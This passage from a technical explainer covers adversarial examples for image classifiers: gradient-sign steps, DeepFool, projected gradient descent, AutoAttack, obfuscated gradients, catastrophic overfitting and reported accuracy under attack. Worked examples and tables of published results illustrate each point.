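In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues derive similar limits for a network's loss, which they treat as exactly quadratic near the input. Their lower limit has the form above, with f replaced by the rise in loss needed to flip the label. For the upper limit, they follow the direction in which the loss curves upwards most. Curvature helps the adversary in that direction, so the upper limit, like the lower one, shrinks as curvature grows.

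Their upper limit is close to the lower one only if that direction is also close to the gradient's. In a CIFAR-10 network, the cosine of the angle between the two directions averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The logistic loss of a two-class linear classifier curves only along the weights, which would give a cosine of exactly 1 even though the classifier's scores don't curve at all, so the alignment in the CIFAR-10 network doesn't mean that its scores curve that way.

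### Joins in ReLU networks

A ReLU network has no finite H. Its scores are linear in pieces, and all the bending is at the joins, where a neuron switches on or off and the gradient jumps. One join can be enough to stop a step. Take a score with one feature,

f(x) = 0.3 − 2x + 2 max(0, x − 0.1).

The linear formula at x = 0 puts the boundary at x = 0.15. But the second term switches on at x = 0.1 and cancels the slope, so the score stays at 0.1 from there on.

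A limit on the total change in the gradient bounds the input margin, whether the gradient changes at joins or along smooth curves. If the gradient changes by at most κ within reach of the step, moving against it lowers the score by at least g − κ per unit of distance, and no perturbation can lower the score by more than g + κ per unit. The input margin is then between f/(g + κ) and f/(g − κ). In the example with f = 0.3 and g = 2.3, a change of up to a tenth of the gradient's length puts the margin between 0.119 and 0.145. The condition only has to hold up to the larger of these distances, and the step can cross many joins if each changes the gradient only slightly and the total change stays within κ.

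### The first tests on networks

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the gradient-sign step because they suspected that networks are nearly linear by design. Gradient-based training works best when gradients neither vanish nor vary wildly, so engineers favour piecewise linear units such as ReLUs. Sigmoids flatten out at extreme inputs, so engineers tune sigmoid networks to operate mostly in the steeper, nearly straight middle of the curve. If networks are nearly linear, an attack derived for linear scores should work on them too.

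The several classifiers tested with one gradient step include a *maxout* network. Each of its neurons outputs the largest of several linear functions, so the network's scores are also piecewise linear.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate after the step | Average confidence in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier with linear scores | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
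| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The rescaled CIFAR-10 pixels had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the perturbation changed each one by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence. After one gradient step with ε = 0.007, about one brightness level in an 8-bit image, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence. It labelled the added pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2 percent confidence.

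Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a *radial basis function* (RBF) network, which scores an input by its distance from stored reference points. Its response shrinks as the input moves away from those points instead of continuing to grow. At ε = 0.25 the network still mislabelled 55.4 percent of the altered digits, but with far less confidence than it had on clean ones. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and every deeper version that resisted the perturbations fit its training data poorly.

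Pure noise produced a similar contrast. A maxout network trained on MNIST gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35 percent of random Gaussian images, with an average confidence of 92.8 percent, while the RBF network never did so. A linear score keeps growing with distance from the training images, so the linear explanation predicts confident answers on noise.

The error rates are weaker evidence for linearity. The softmax classifier's scores are linear by construction, so its 99.9 percent error rate isn't evidence about networks. For the maxout networks, the result shows that the gradient still points in a useful direction some distance away, but a score can curve substantially and still fall below zero by the end of a large step. A test at one fixed ε can't distinguish a nearly linear score from a curved one. Repeated steps with fresh gradients can do far better than a single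 step, which would be impossible if the scores were linear and there were only two classes. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the curvature study, one sign step of 4/255 reduced accuracy to 38 percent, and twenty smaller steps reduced it to 0.2 percent.

### Broad regions and shared mistakes

If a score is linear, the perturbations that flip its label are all those on the far side of a plane. A perturbation that points 60 degrees away from the best l2 direction still works if it is twice as long. Adversarial examples should therefore be common, and an adversary shouldn't need to find an exact perturbation.

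Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε along the gradient-sign direction and recorded the scores. The errors occurred in continuous stretches of the line rather than in scattered pockets. This is further evidence against the speculation that adversarial examples are rare but dense, though they tested only one direction per image.

Broad regions of error would also help explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. If so, two networks would have similar gradients and overlapping regions of error, and they should tend to make the same mistake.

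To test this, they altered MNIST digits to make a maxout network misclassify them, then ran the softmax classifier and the RBF network on the same digits. They compared the labels on the digits that the maxout network got wrong.

| Second classifier | Same wrong label as the maxout network | Same wrong label, when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

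Two classifiers choosing at random among the nine wrong labels would agree about 11 percent of the time. The baseline is probably higher, since classifiers rarely spread their mistakes evenly over the digits. The linear classifier agreed with the maxout network much more often than the RBF network did, as the hypothesis predicts. The RBF network's 54.3 percent agreement is harder to explain. Goodfellow and colleagues read it as a sign that this network is partly linear, and they accept that their hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

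Averaging several networks gave little protection. Twelve maxout networks, trained from different random starting weights, together mislabelled 91.1 percent of digits altered to fool the whole group and 87.9 percent of digits altered to fool only one member. If the networks' gradients had pointed in unrelated directions, a perturbation aimed at one network would have had little effect on the average of all twelve.

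Adversarial training reduced the transfer of adversarial examples between networks but did not eliminate it. An adversarially trained maxout network misclassified 19.6 percent of digits altered to fool an ordinary one, and the ordinary network misclassified 40.9 percent of digits altered to fool the adversarially trained one.

### DeepFool

A natural remedy for a changing gradient is to measure it again. DeepFool applies the linear distance formula, moves to the point where the formula puts the boundary, and repeats the calculation there until the label changes. With two classes, each move is

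−f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient at the current point. This is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. With more classes, DeepFool also rechecks at each point which competitor's boundary is nearest.

The curved example with H = 1 shows how quickly repeated steps can converge. Suppose the score at distance r along the step is 0.3 − 2.3r + r²/2. The first move goes to r = 0.1304 and leaves a score of 0.0085. The gradient there has shrunk to 2.17, so the second move adds 0.0039 and leaves a score of 0.000008 at r = 0.1344, which is the true boundary to four decimal places. In general, one move leaves a score of at most Hf²/(2g²), so when curvature is low each move roughly squares the remaining error. In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, DeepFool typically needed fewer than three moves.

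The DeepFool paper compared its method's perturbations with those of the gradient-sign step on six networks. The figures below are the l2 norm of the perturbation divided by the l2 norm of the image, averaged over the test images.

| Network | Images | DeepFool | Gradient-sign step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 3.5 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 5 |
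| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 4 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 13 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 25 |

On GoogLeNet, DeepFool changed the label with a perturbation about one five-hundredth the size of the image. The sign step needed a perturbation about 25 times as large as DeepFool's, but it took 80 milliseconds per image, while DeepFool took 800.

The comparison is unfair to the sign step because it measures l2 norms, while the sign step is designed to keep the l-infinity norm small. For a linear score, the sign step needs an l2 norm about 1.25 times the minimum if the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, but ten times the minimum if one feature in a hundred carries nearly all of the gradient.

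The sign step also used a single ε for all images, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90 percent of them. This ε had to be large enough to flip hard images, so the easy ones got a far larger perturbation than they needed. DeepFool fitted its perturbation to each image. If the margins followed an exponential distribution, an ε large enough for 90 percent of the images would be 2.3 times the average margin, even if every sign step went in the best possible direction.

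Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the comparison in the l-infinity norm for the four smaller networks, which removes the first problem but leaves the second, the single ε. The sign step's perturbations were only 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's. The single ε could explain most of that gap, so these four results are weak evidence of how good the sign step's direction is.

On GoogLeNet, normally distributed gradient entries and exponentially distributed margins would together explain a factor of about 3, far less than 25. The gradient entries may be much more uneven than a normal distribution, or the margins more spread out, but part of the gap probably comes from the network's nonlinearity. The researchers also found that on some datasets, even a very large ε did not fool the network on all images. With linear scores, a large enough step always succeeds unless clipping shortens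 it.

DeepFool's perturbations aren't the smallest possible either. Each move is the shortest from the current point, but together the moves need not form the shortest route from the original image. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) points out that the smallest l2 perturbation must end exactly on the boundary and meet it at a right angle. In tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an 18-layer network, DeepFool's perturbations often failed both conditions, and many still fooled the network after being shrunk by several percent.

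Their program runs DeepFool until the label flips, then projects the total perturbation onto the gradient direction at the point it has reached, and repeats both stages as needed. This lowered the median l2 norm of the perturbation on CIFAR-10 from 0.15 to 0.10, but took 32 gradient calculations instead of 14. DeepFool's estimates of the input margin were therefore typically about 50% too large, so the sign step was also further from the true minimum than the first comparison suggested.

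### Why one step works on random networks

Experiments show that a gradient step often flips a network's label. Since 2020, a series of theorems has explained why this happens in untrained networks with random weights.

Suppose each of the d input features is about 1 in size, so the input's l2 norm is about √d. With the usual scaling of random weights, the score's magnitude and the l2 norm of its gradient are both typically about 1. The linear formula then gives a distance to the boundary of about 1, which is 1/√d of the input's norm. For a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, that is about a quarter of one percent.

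The rest of the proof has to show that the gradient hardly changes over that distance. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, do this for networks with one hidden layer of k neurons:

f(x) = (1/√k) × the sum over neurons of a_j ψ(w_j·x).

Each a_j is +1 or −1 at random, each w_j is a random weight vector of length about 1, and ψ is the function each neuron applies, such as ReLU. For ReLU, the squared score and the squared length of the gradient both average 1/2.

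For a smooth ψ, the curvature is at most about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, because the curvature in any direction is a sum of many small contributions with random signs, which mostly cancel. The condition g² > 2Hf therefore holds easily when d is large, since the curvature H shrinks while f and g stay about the same size. The network's gradient can still change a lot over distances comparable to √d, but an adversary doesn't need to move the input that far.

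ReLU networks need a separate argument because the ReLU function has a kink at zero. A neuron switches on or off only if the perturbation changes the sign of w_j·x. For the photograph, a step of length 1 in a fixed direction at right angles to the input switches fewer than one neuron in a thousand. But the gradient's direction depends on the same random weights, so the proof has to cover every direction at once. The proof works if the hidden layer is somewhat wider than the input but not exponentially wide.

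Bubeck and colleagues also ran the attack on random networks. With one hidden layer and more than about 50 features and 50 neurons, a single gradient step flipped the label of every input they sampled. The same happened in large enough networks with up to six hidden layers. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the proof also works with the direction of the sum of a_j w_j, which is the same for every input. Adding or subtracting this one pattern, depending on the input, would then flip most labels, much as the pattern of weight signs did for the linear classifier of 3s and 7s.

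### Extending the theorem to more networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first result of this kind. It covers ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers, provided each layer is much narrower than the one before. The adversary follows the gradient in many tiny steps instead of one. They show that the gradient can't become small anywhere near the input, because too few neurons switch off, so the score keeps falling until it changes sign. The total distance moved is again about 1/√d of the input's length, up to logarithmic factors.

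Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the requirement that layers shrink in width. They proved that one gradient step is enough in networks of any fixed depth, provided that no layer is vastly wider than another. The constants in the theorem get worse as depth grows. Some limit on depth is necessary because, as they also proved, a random ReLU network can be deep enough to compute an almost constant function, whose sign an adversary cannot flip.

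*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the upper limit on width and allows many more choices of ψ. The result rules out the possibility that extremely wide random networks are safer than merely wide ones. Earlier proofs showed that the score is nearly linear throughout a region around the input, but this proof needs it to be nearly linear only along the gradient, the direction in which the adversary moves.

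These theorems all concern fully connected networks, while most image classifiers of the period were convolutional. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, closed much of that gap. Their proof needs three facts, each of which holds with high probability for constants a and C:

- The score is at most a in size.
- The gradient at the input has length at least C.
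- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

A step of length 2a/C then changes the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The theorem gives a success probability of at least 95 percent for networks with a fixed number of layers and enough positions in the image. It requires a smooth ψ, which excludes ReLU but allows smoothed versions of it. The number of channels also can't grow too much from layer to layer.

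The theorems use l2 steps along the gradient itself, not its signs. The sign step should also work where the proof covers every direction near the input, as Bubeck and colleagues' does. The gradient's entries in these networks roughly follow a bell curve, so the sign step would need to be only about 1.25 times as long as the gradient step.

### From random weights to trained ones

A random network's labels are arbitrary, so flipping one isn't a meaningful error. Training could increase the scores without increasing the gradients as much, which would move the decision boundary farther from the inputs. It could also make the gradients change faster as the input changes. Bartlett and colleagues do not establish whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

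The distances found in trained networks are roughly of the predicted order. For GoogLeNet, 1/√d is 0.0026 and DeepFool's average relative perturbation was 0.0019. For the better of the two CIFAR-10 networks, the prediction is 0.018 and the average was 0.023. The match is poorer on MNIST, where the prediction is 0.036 and the averages for two networks were 0.11 and 0.20. Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with two to eight layers to separate even digits from odd ones, after rescaling every image to an l2 norm of 28. Perturbations of a few units were enough to flip most of the labels, compared with the theorem's scale of 1. These matches don't show what causes the small distances, because a steep network with high scores can have the same margins as a shallow-sloped one with low scores.

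In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) prove that one gradient step still finds adversarial examples after *lazy training*, in which a network has so many neurons that it can learn its task while its weights barely move. The networks generalise well to new inputs, so the flips are real errors. The earlier argument carries over because the weights stay close to their random starting values, but the weights of practical networks often move much further.

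Melamed and colleagues allow the weights to move further but restrict the data. They study two-layer networks with smooth neurons, trained on inputs that lie in a flat subspace of much lower dimension than the input space. Training changes each first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so the part perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. In those perpendicular directions, the trained network still has a sizeable gradient that changes little over the distances an adversary needs. The theorem doesn't cover directions within the subspace, and real images don't lie exactly in such a subspace.

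Melamed and colleagues also measured how much the gradient changes in adversarially trained classifiers for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They moved each test image in 100 equal steps to an l-infinity distance of 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and compared the gradient at each point with the one at the start. The gradient barely changed along random directions. The changes accumulated along adversarial directions, but the scores in their examples still followed the linear prediction closely. The average change was nearly the same for both datasets, although the ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many features.

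Ordinarily trained networks may be less linear than these. In their curvature study, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network on DeepFool's adversarial examples. The curvature of its loss fell sharply, and the network became more resistant to attack.

This fits poorly with the claim that networks are fragile because they are too linear. In the formulas above, a small margin comes from a low score or a steep gradient, and low curvature only makes the margin easier to predict. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by training a network with a curvature penalty instead of adversarial examples. Under a 20-step attack with a limit of 8/255, it kept 36.3 percent accuracy, compared with zero for an ordinary network and 43.7 percent for an adversarially trained one. The penalty may also have made the gradients less steep, so the experiment doesn't isolate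 curvature as the cause, but a network can clearly become more linear and harder to fool at the same time.

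## When one gradient step misleads

A gradient-sign step of size ε tests a single perturbation. If a two-class score is linear, that perturbation is the worst one of its size, so an input that keeps its label has an l-infinity margin of at least ε. With a neural network, an input can keep its label after the step even though a perturbation much smaller than ε would change it.

### Curvature inside the permitted range

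Suppose a classifier has the one-feature score f(x) = 0.3 − 8x + 40x², the input is x = 0 and the perturbation limit is ε = 0.2. The slope at the input is −8, so a one-step attack moves to x = 0.2. The score there is 0.3 again and the label is unchanged. But the score is negative everywhere between 0.05 and 0.15, so the input margin is 0.05 and the step went past the interval where the label flips. With ε = 0.1 the same attack would have succeeded, so a larger limit can make a one-step attack look weaker.

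The gradient can also point away from the nearest boundary. The score

f(x) = 0.3 + x − 10 max(0, x − 0.02)

rises to the right of x = 0 at first, so a step with ε = 0.1 goes left, to a score of 0.2. On the right, the score turns down at 0.02, crosses zero at 0.056 and reaches −0.4 at 0.1.

### A loss too flat to follow

The size of the loss gradient depends on the probability of the wrong label, which is tiny when the classifier is confident. The sign step uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so a small gradient doesn't affect it unless the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

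For the score f(x) = 0.3 − 3x, the input margin at x = 0 is 0.1 and the loss has a slope of about 1.28. Multiplying the score by 1,000 does not move the boundary, but it reduces the wrong label's probability to e^(−300) and the slope to about 10^(−127). 32-bit arithmetic rounds this slope to zero, as it does anything below about 10^(−45). The sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves the input unchanged, and the classifier seems robust to perturbations of any size.

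Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a published CIFAR-10 defence whose loss gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes no label, made the same attack far more effective. A gradient can also shrink gradually. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, used repeated sign steps to raise a network's confidence in the true label, and the norm of the loss gradient fell over those steps.

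### Hidden and scrambled gradients

Some defences make gradients useless by design. Suppose a classifier rounds its input x to the nearest 0.1 and then computes 0.25 − 3x. The gradient of its score is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. But moving the input from 0 to 0.06 changes the rounded value to 0.1 and the score from 0.25 to −0.05. An attacker can still round when computing the score but ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. The gradient is then −3, so the attacker can see that increasing x lowers the score.

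Random defences need a different remedy, which is to average the slope over many runs. Suppose a classifier transforms each input at random, and the slope is 5 on half of its runs and −11 on the other half. The average slope is −3, but a single run gives the wrong direction half the time. Averaging twenty runs cuts the chance of a wrong direction to about 6 percent.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed both remedies into general attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), and added a third for defences that process an input many times in a loop. If each of fifty rounds shrinks the slope to a tenth, the final slope is 10^(−50), which again rounds to zero. The third remedy rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

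They tried these attacks on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to resist attackers with full knowledge of the network, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits set in each defence's paper. Accuracy fell to 0 percent for four, 5 and 9 percent for two, and 55 percent for the last. The other two defences used adversarial training and did not obfuscate gradients. One kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255.

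Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is failing for lack of a useful gradient:

- One step succeeds more often than many steps.
- An attack that ignores gradients does better than one that uses them.
- Unlimited perturbations do not succeed every time.
- Random search finds errors where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising ε does not raise the success rate.

They warn that these signs may miss some cases.

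### Projected gradient descent

The usual remedy for curvature is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD), in the form that became standard with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), works as follows under an l-infinity limit:

1. Start at the original input or at a random point within ε of it.
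2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip every feature so that it lies within ε of its original value and within the valid range.
5. Return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

The clipping in step 4 is the "projection". One step from the original input with α = ε is the gradient-sign step.

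On the score 0.3 − 8x + 40x², PGD with α = 0.05 moves to 0.05 and then to 0.1, where the score is −0.1 and the slope is zero, so it reaches the error that the single step jumped over. On the score that first rises to the right, more steps do not help, because every gradient on the left side points left and the attack ends at x = −0.1 with the label unchanged. A random start helps if it falls to the right of 0.02, which has a probability of 40 percent. The probability that ten random starts all miss is about 0.6 percent. In an image with thousands of features, however, the starting points that lead to an error can fill a far smaller share of the permitted box.

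Mądry and colleagues looked for high-loss points that a single run of projected gradient descent (PGD) might miss. They ran PGD on individual images from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended far apart but at similar losses, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that the experiment cannot rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

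PGD also fails when gradients vanish or mislead. It can miss a flip because it normally maximises the cross-entropy, which can be highest at a point where the label is still correct. A flip that PGD finds proves that the input margin is at most ε, but failing to find one does not prove that the margin is larger. *Accuracy under attack*, the share of test images that keep their correct label, is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst permitted perturbations.

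This limit usually drops as the attack improves. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255. It correctly labelled 87.3 percent of test images when they were clean, 56.1 percent after one gradient-sign step, 50.0 percent after seven PGD steps and 45.8 percent after twenty.

### Margin losses and combined attacks

An attack can avoid the saturated loss by using a loss based on score differences. The simplest margin loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the true class's score. Its gradient doesn't fade as the classifier grows confident, but its value still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores and call the result the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR).

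Suppose the true class scores 3.0 and the next two score 2.4 and 1.0. The simple margin loss is −0.6 and the DLR loss is −0.6/2.0 = −0.3. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes the margin loss to −60 and reduces the cross-entropy from 0.52 to about 10^(−26), but the DLR loss is still −0.3.

Croce and Hein also automated the choice of step size. Their version of PGD, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, each time returning to the best point found so far. Across 43 networks trained to resist l-infinity attacks, changing the loss affected accuracy more than automating the step size. With the cross-entropy loss, average accuracy was 54.8 percent under the best-performing fixed-step PGD and 54.0 percent under Auto-PGD. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.5 percent.

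Their suite, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them flips its label. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using a DLR loss aimed at chosen wrong classes. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps the ones that help.

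The table lists accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of about 8/255 for the network of Mądry et al. and for three later defences, by Atzmon et al. (2019), Pang et al. (2020) and Xiao et al. (2020).

| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
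| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

An evaluator who attacked the Pang network using only the cross-entropy would have measured 89.5 percent accuracy, when the true figure is zero. On the Xiao network, FAB flipped no images. The attack without gradients did best there, which is one warning sign of a masked gradient. AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 defended networks. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

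PGD alone can still rank networks wrongly. In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a new form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Raising one of its settings from 0.8 to 1.0 increased accuracy from 59.0 to 61.8 percent under 20-step PGD but lowered it from 54.0 to 52.7 percent under AutoAttack, which remains a popular benchmark (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). Accuracy also rose under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy, so a better choice of step size would not have exposed the problem, but the targeted DLR attack did.

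### Training against one step

Adversarial training with a ten-step attack is roughly ten times as slow as ordinary training. One gradient step takes much less computation, and with it Goodfellow and colleagues cut their maxout network's error rate on gradient-sign examples from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. They trained the network on an equal mixture of the loss on clean digits and the loss on the same digits after the step. The error rate on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.84 percent, and a larger version reached about 0.78 percent. When the network did mislabel an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4 percent.

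That result measures resistance to the kind of attack the network trained on. A network can do well on it by moving the boundary farther from the images, or by curving its scores so that the gradient-sign step lands at a point it still classifies correctly. The score 0.3 − 8x + 40x² is curved in this way. Training with ε = 0.2 would not reveal a problem with it, although an error lies a quarter of that distance away.

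### Catastrophic overfitting

Large networks trained against a one-step attack sometimes suddenly lose their resistance to stronger attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this *catastrophic overfitting*. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 against one gradient-sign step at ε = 8/255 and tested them with PGD, using 50 steps and 10 random starts. A network whose training attack started at the original image had 85.18 percent accuracy on clean images and 0.00 percent under PGD. Starting the training step from a random point within the limit raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01 percent, and also lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it to 46.06 percent. Training against seven-step PGD gave 50.69 percent but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

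Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) showed in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that random starts do not work by making the training perturbations more varied. Wong and colleagues had thought that they worked by training the network on perturbations from the whole permitted box, whereas the plain sign step reaches only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained against ten-step PGD with every perturbation pushed out to a corner, and accuracy under attack was 50.6 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for normal PGD training.

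Their own explanation is that random starts help by shortening the perturbation. After a random start, a step of 10/255 and clipping, many features end up short of the limit, and the typical l2 norm is about 7/255 × √d instead of 8/255 × √d. The gradient approximates the change in loss more accurately over a shorter distance. Plain gradient-sign training with a step of 7/255 and no randomness did about as well as training with random starts (45.4 and 45.6 percent, when they stopped both before any collapse). The explanation also covers a failure that Wong and colleagues had observed with a step of 16/255, twice the limit. Every feature then ends at the limit wherever it started, so the perturbation has its full length again, and accuracy under PGD was 0.00 percent.

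Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the collapse during training. To measure local linearity, they computed the *gradient alignment*, the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it. It is 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout the box and near 0 if the two directions are unrelated. Around the 23rd *epoch*, or pass through the training data, the figures on test images changed as follows within a single epoch.

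| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after one gradient-sign step | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The network now classified gradient-sign examples about as accurately as clean images, but it misclassified every PGD example. Someone who measured accuracy only against the training attack would have seen a sudden improvement.

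The collapse also occurred in a shallow network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, so small changes to the image switched many ReLUs on or off and changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

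Their remedy, GradAlign, adds to the training loss a penalty that grows as gradient alignment falls. The next table compares training methods on CIFAR-10, with the same ε for training and the PGD test.

| Training attack | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| One step, random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
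| One step with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

Random starts only postpone the collapse to larger ε, while GradAlign prevented it at every ε tested, up to 32/255. GradAlign's penalty acts directly on the gradient, so its success is good evidence that lost linearity helps cause the collapse. But the penalty makes one-step training about three times as slow, which cancels much of the time saved by using one step. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of models trained with GradAlign to 44.5 percent at 8/255 and 20.6 percent at 16/255.

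On ImageNet, one-step training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255 it collapsed only with random starts, the opposite of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat these runs often enough to find out why.

### Recent work on the cause

A loss of linearity describes the collapse well but doesn't explain why it happens suddenly during training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that a few "abnormal adversarial examples" appear before the collapse. These are training images whose loss falls after the gradient-sign step instead of rising. The curved score above behaves this way at ε = 0.25, where the step raises the score from 0.3 to 0.8. Penalizing these examples prevented the collapse with little extra computation.

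*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a *backdoor*, a pattern that switches a network to a different behaviour. On this account, the network overfits to the training attack's perturbation as if it were a trigger, which is consistent with the jump in accuracy on gradient-sign examples.

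*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45 to 0.5 percent in one epoch, with no consistent warning in the usual training records. Checkpoints saved every 100 batches showed the weights drifting in a direction that the training loss does not reflect. This is compatible with the abnormal examples, which the usual records don't include. None of these explanations has displaced the others, and the remedies reviewed in *SORA* (2026) still differ widely, including added noise, penalties and step sizes that adapt during training.

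### Current accuracy under attack

Ordinary image classifiers have almost no defence against repeated gradient steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 without any defence. Its accuracy was 94.0 percent on clean images and 0.0 percent under PGD, a repeated-step attack, at 8/255.

Adversarial training makes networks much more robust, but they still misclassify many perturbed images. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust CIFAR-10 networks were 27 to 64 percent accurate under AutoAttack at an l-infinity limit of 8/255. On clean images they were 82 to 94 percent accurate, compared with a median of 99.4 percent for the ten best ordinary networks. In the available comparisons between networks of the same design, the robust one was 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on clean images. The loss of clean accuracy was smallest under an l2 limit of 0.5, where some robust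 networks matched the ordinary ones.

The best networks do better than that range suggests. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites 70.7 percent accuracy under attack for a 2023 network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack with the same l-infinity limit. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a 2023 network from the same group ranked only fifth there by June 2026. Standard PGD training gives lower accuracy under attack. Ye and colleagues measured 51.8 percent for a 34-layer network that scored 85.7 percent on clean images.

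Accuracy falls further when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, with the same limit and attack, the robust networks in *VanillaBench* kept an accuracy of 16 to 54 percent. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, evaluators usually halve the limit to 4/255. Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained network from 2019 at that limit. It labelled 63.4 percent of photographs correctly when they were clean and 27.6 percent under AutoAttack.

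## Proving that a label cannot flip

A *certified radius* is a perturbation size below which a proof shows that the label cannot change. A failed attack does not prove this, because a stronger attack might succeed.

### From score margin to radius

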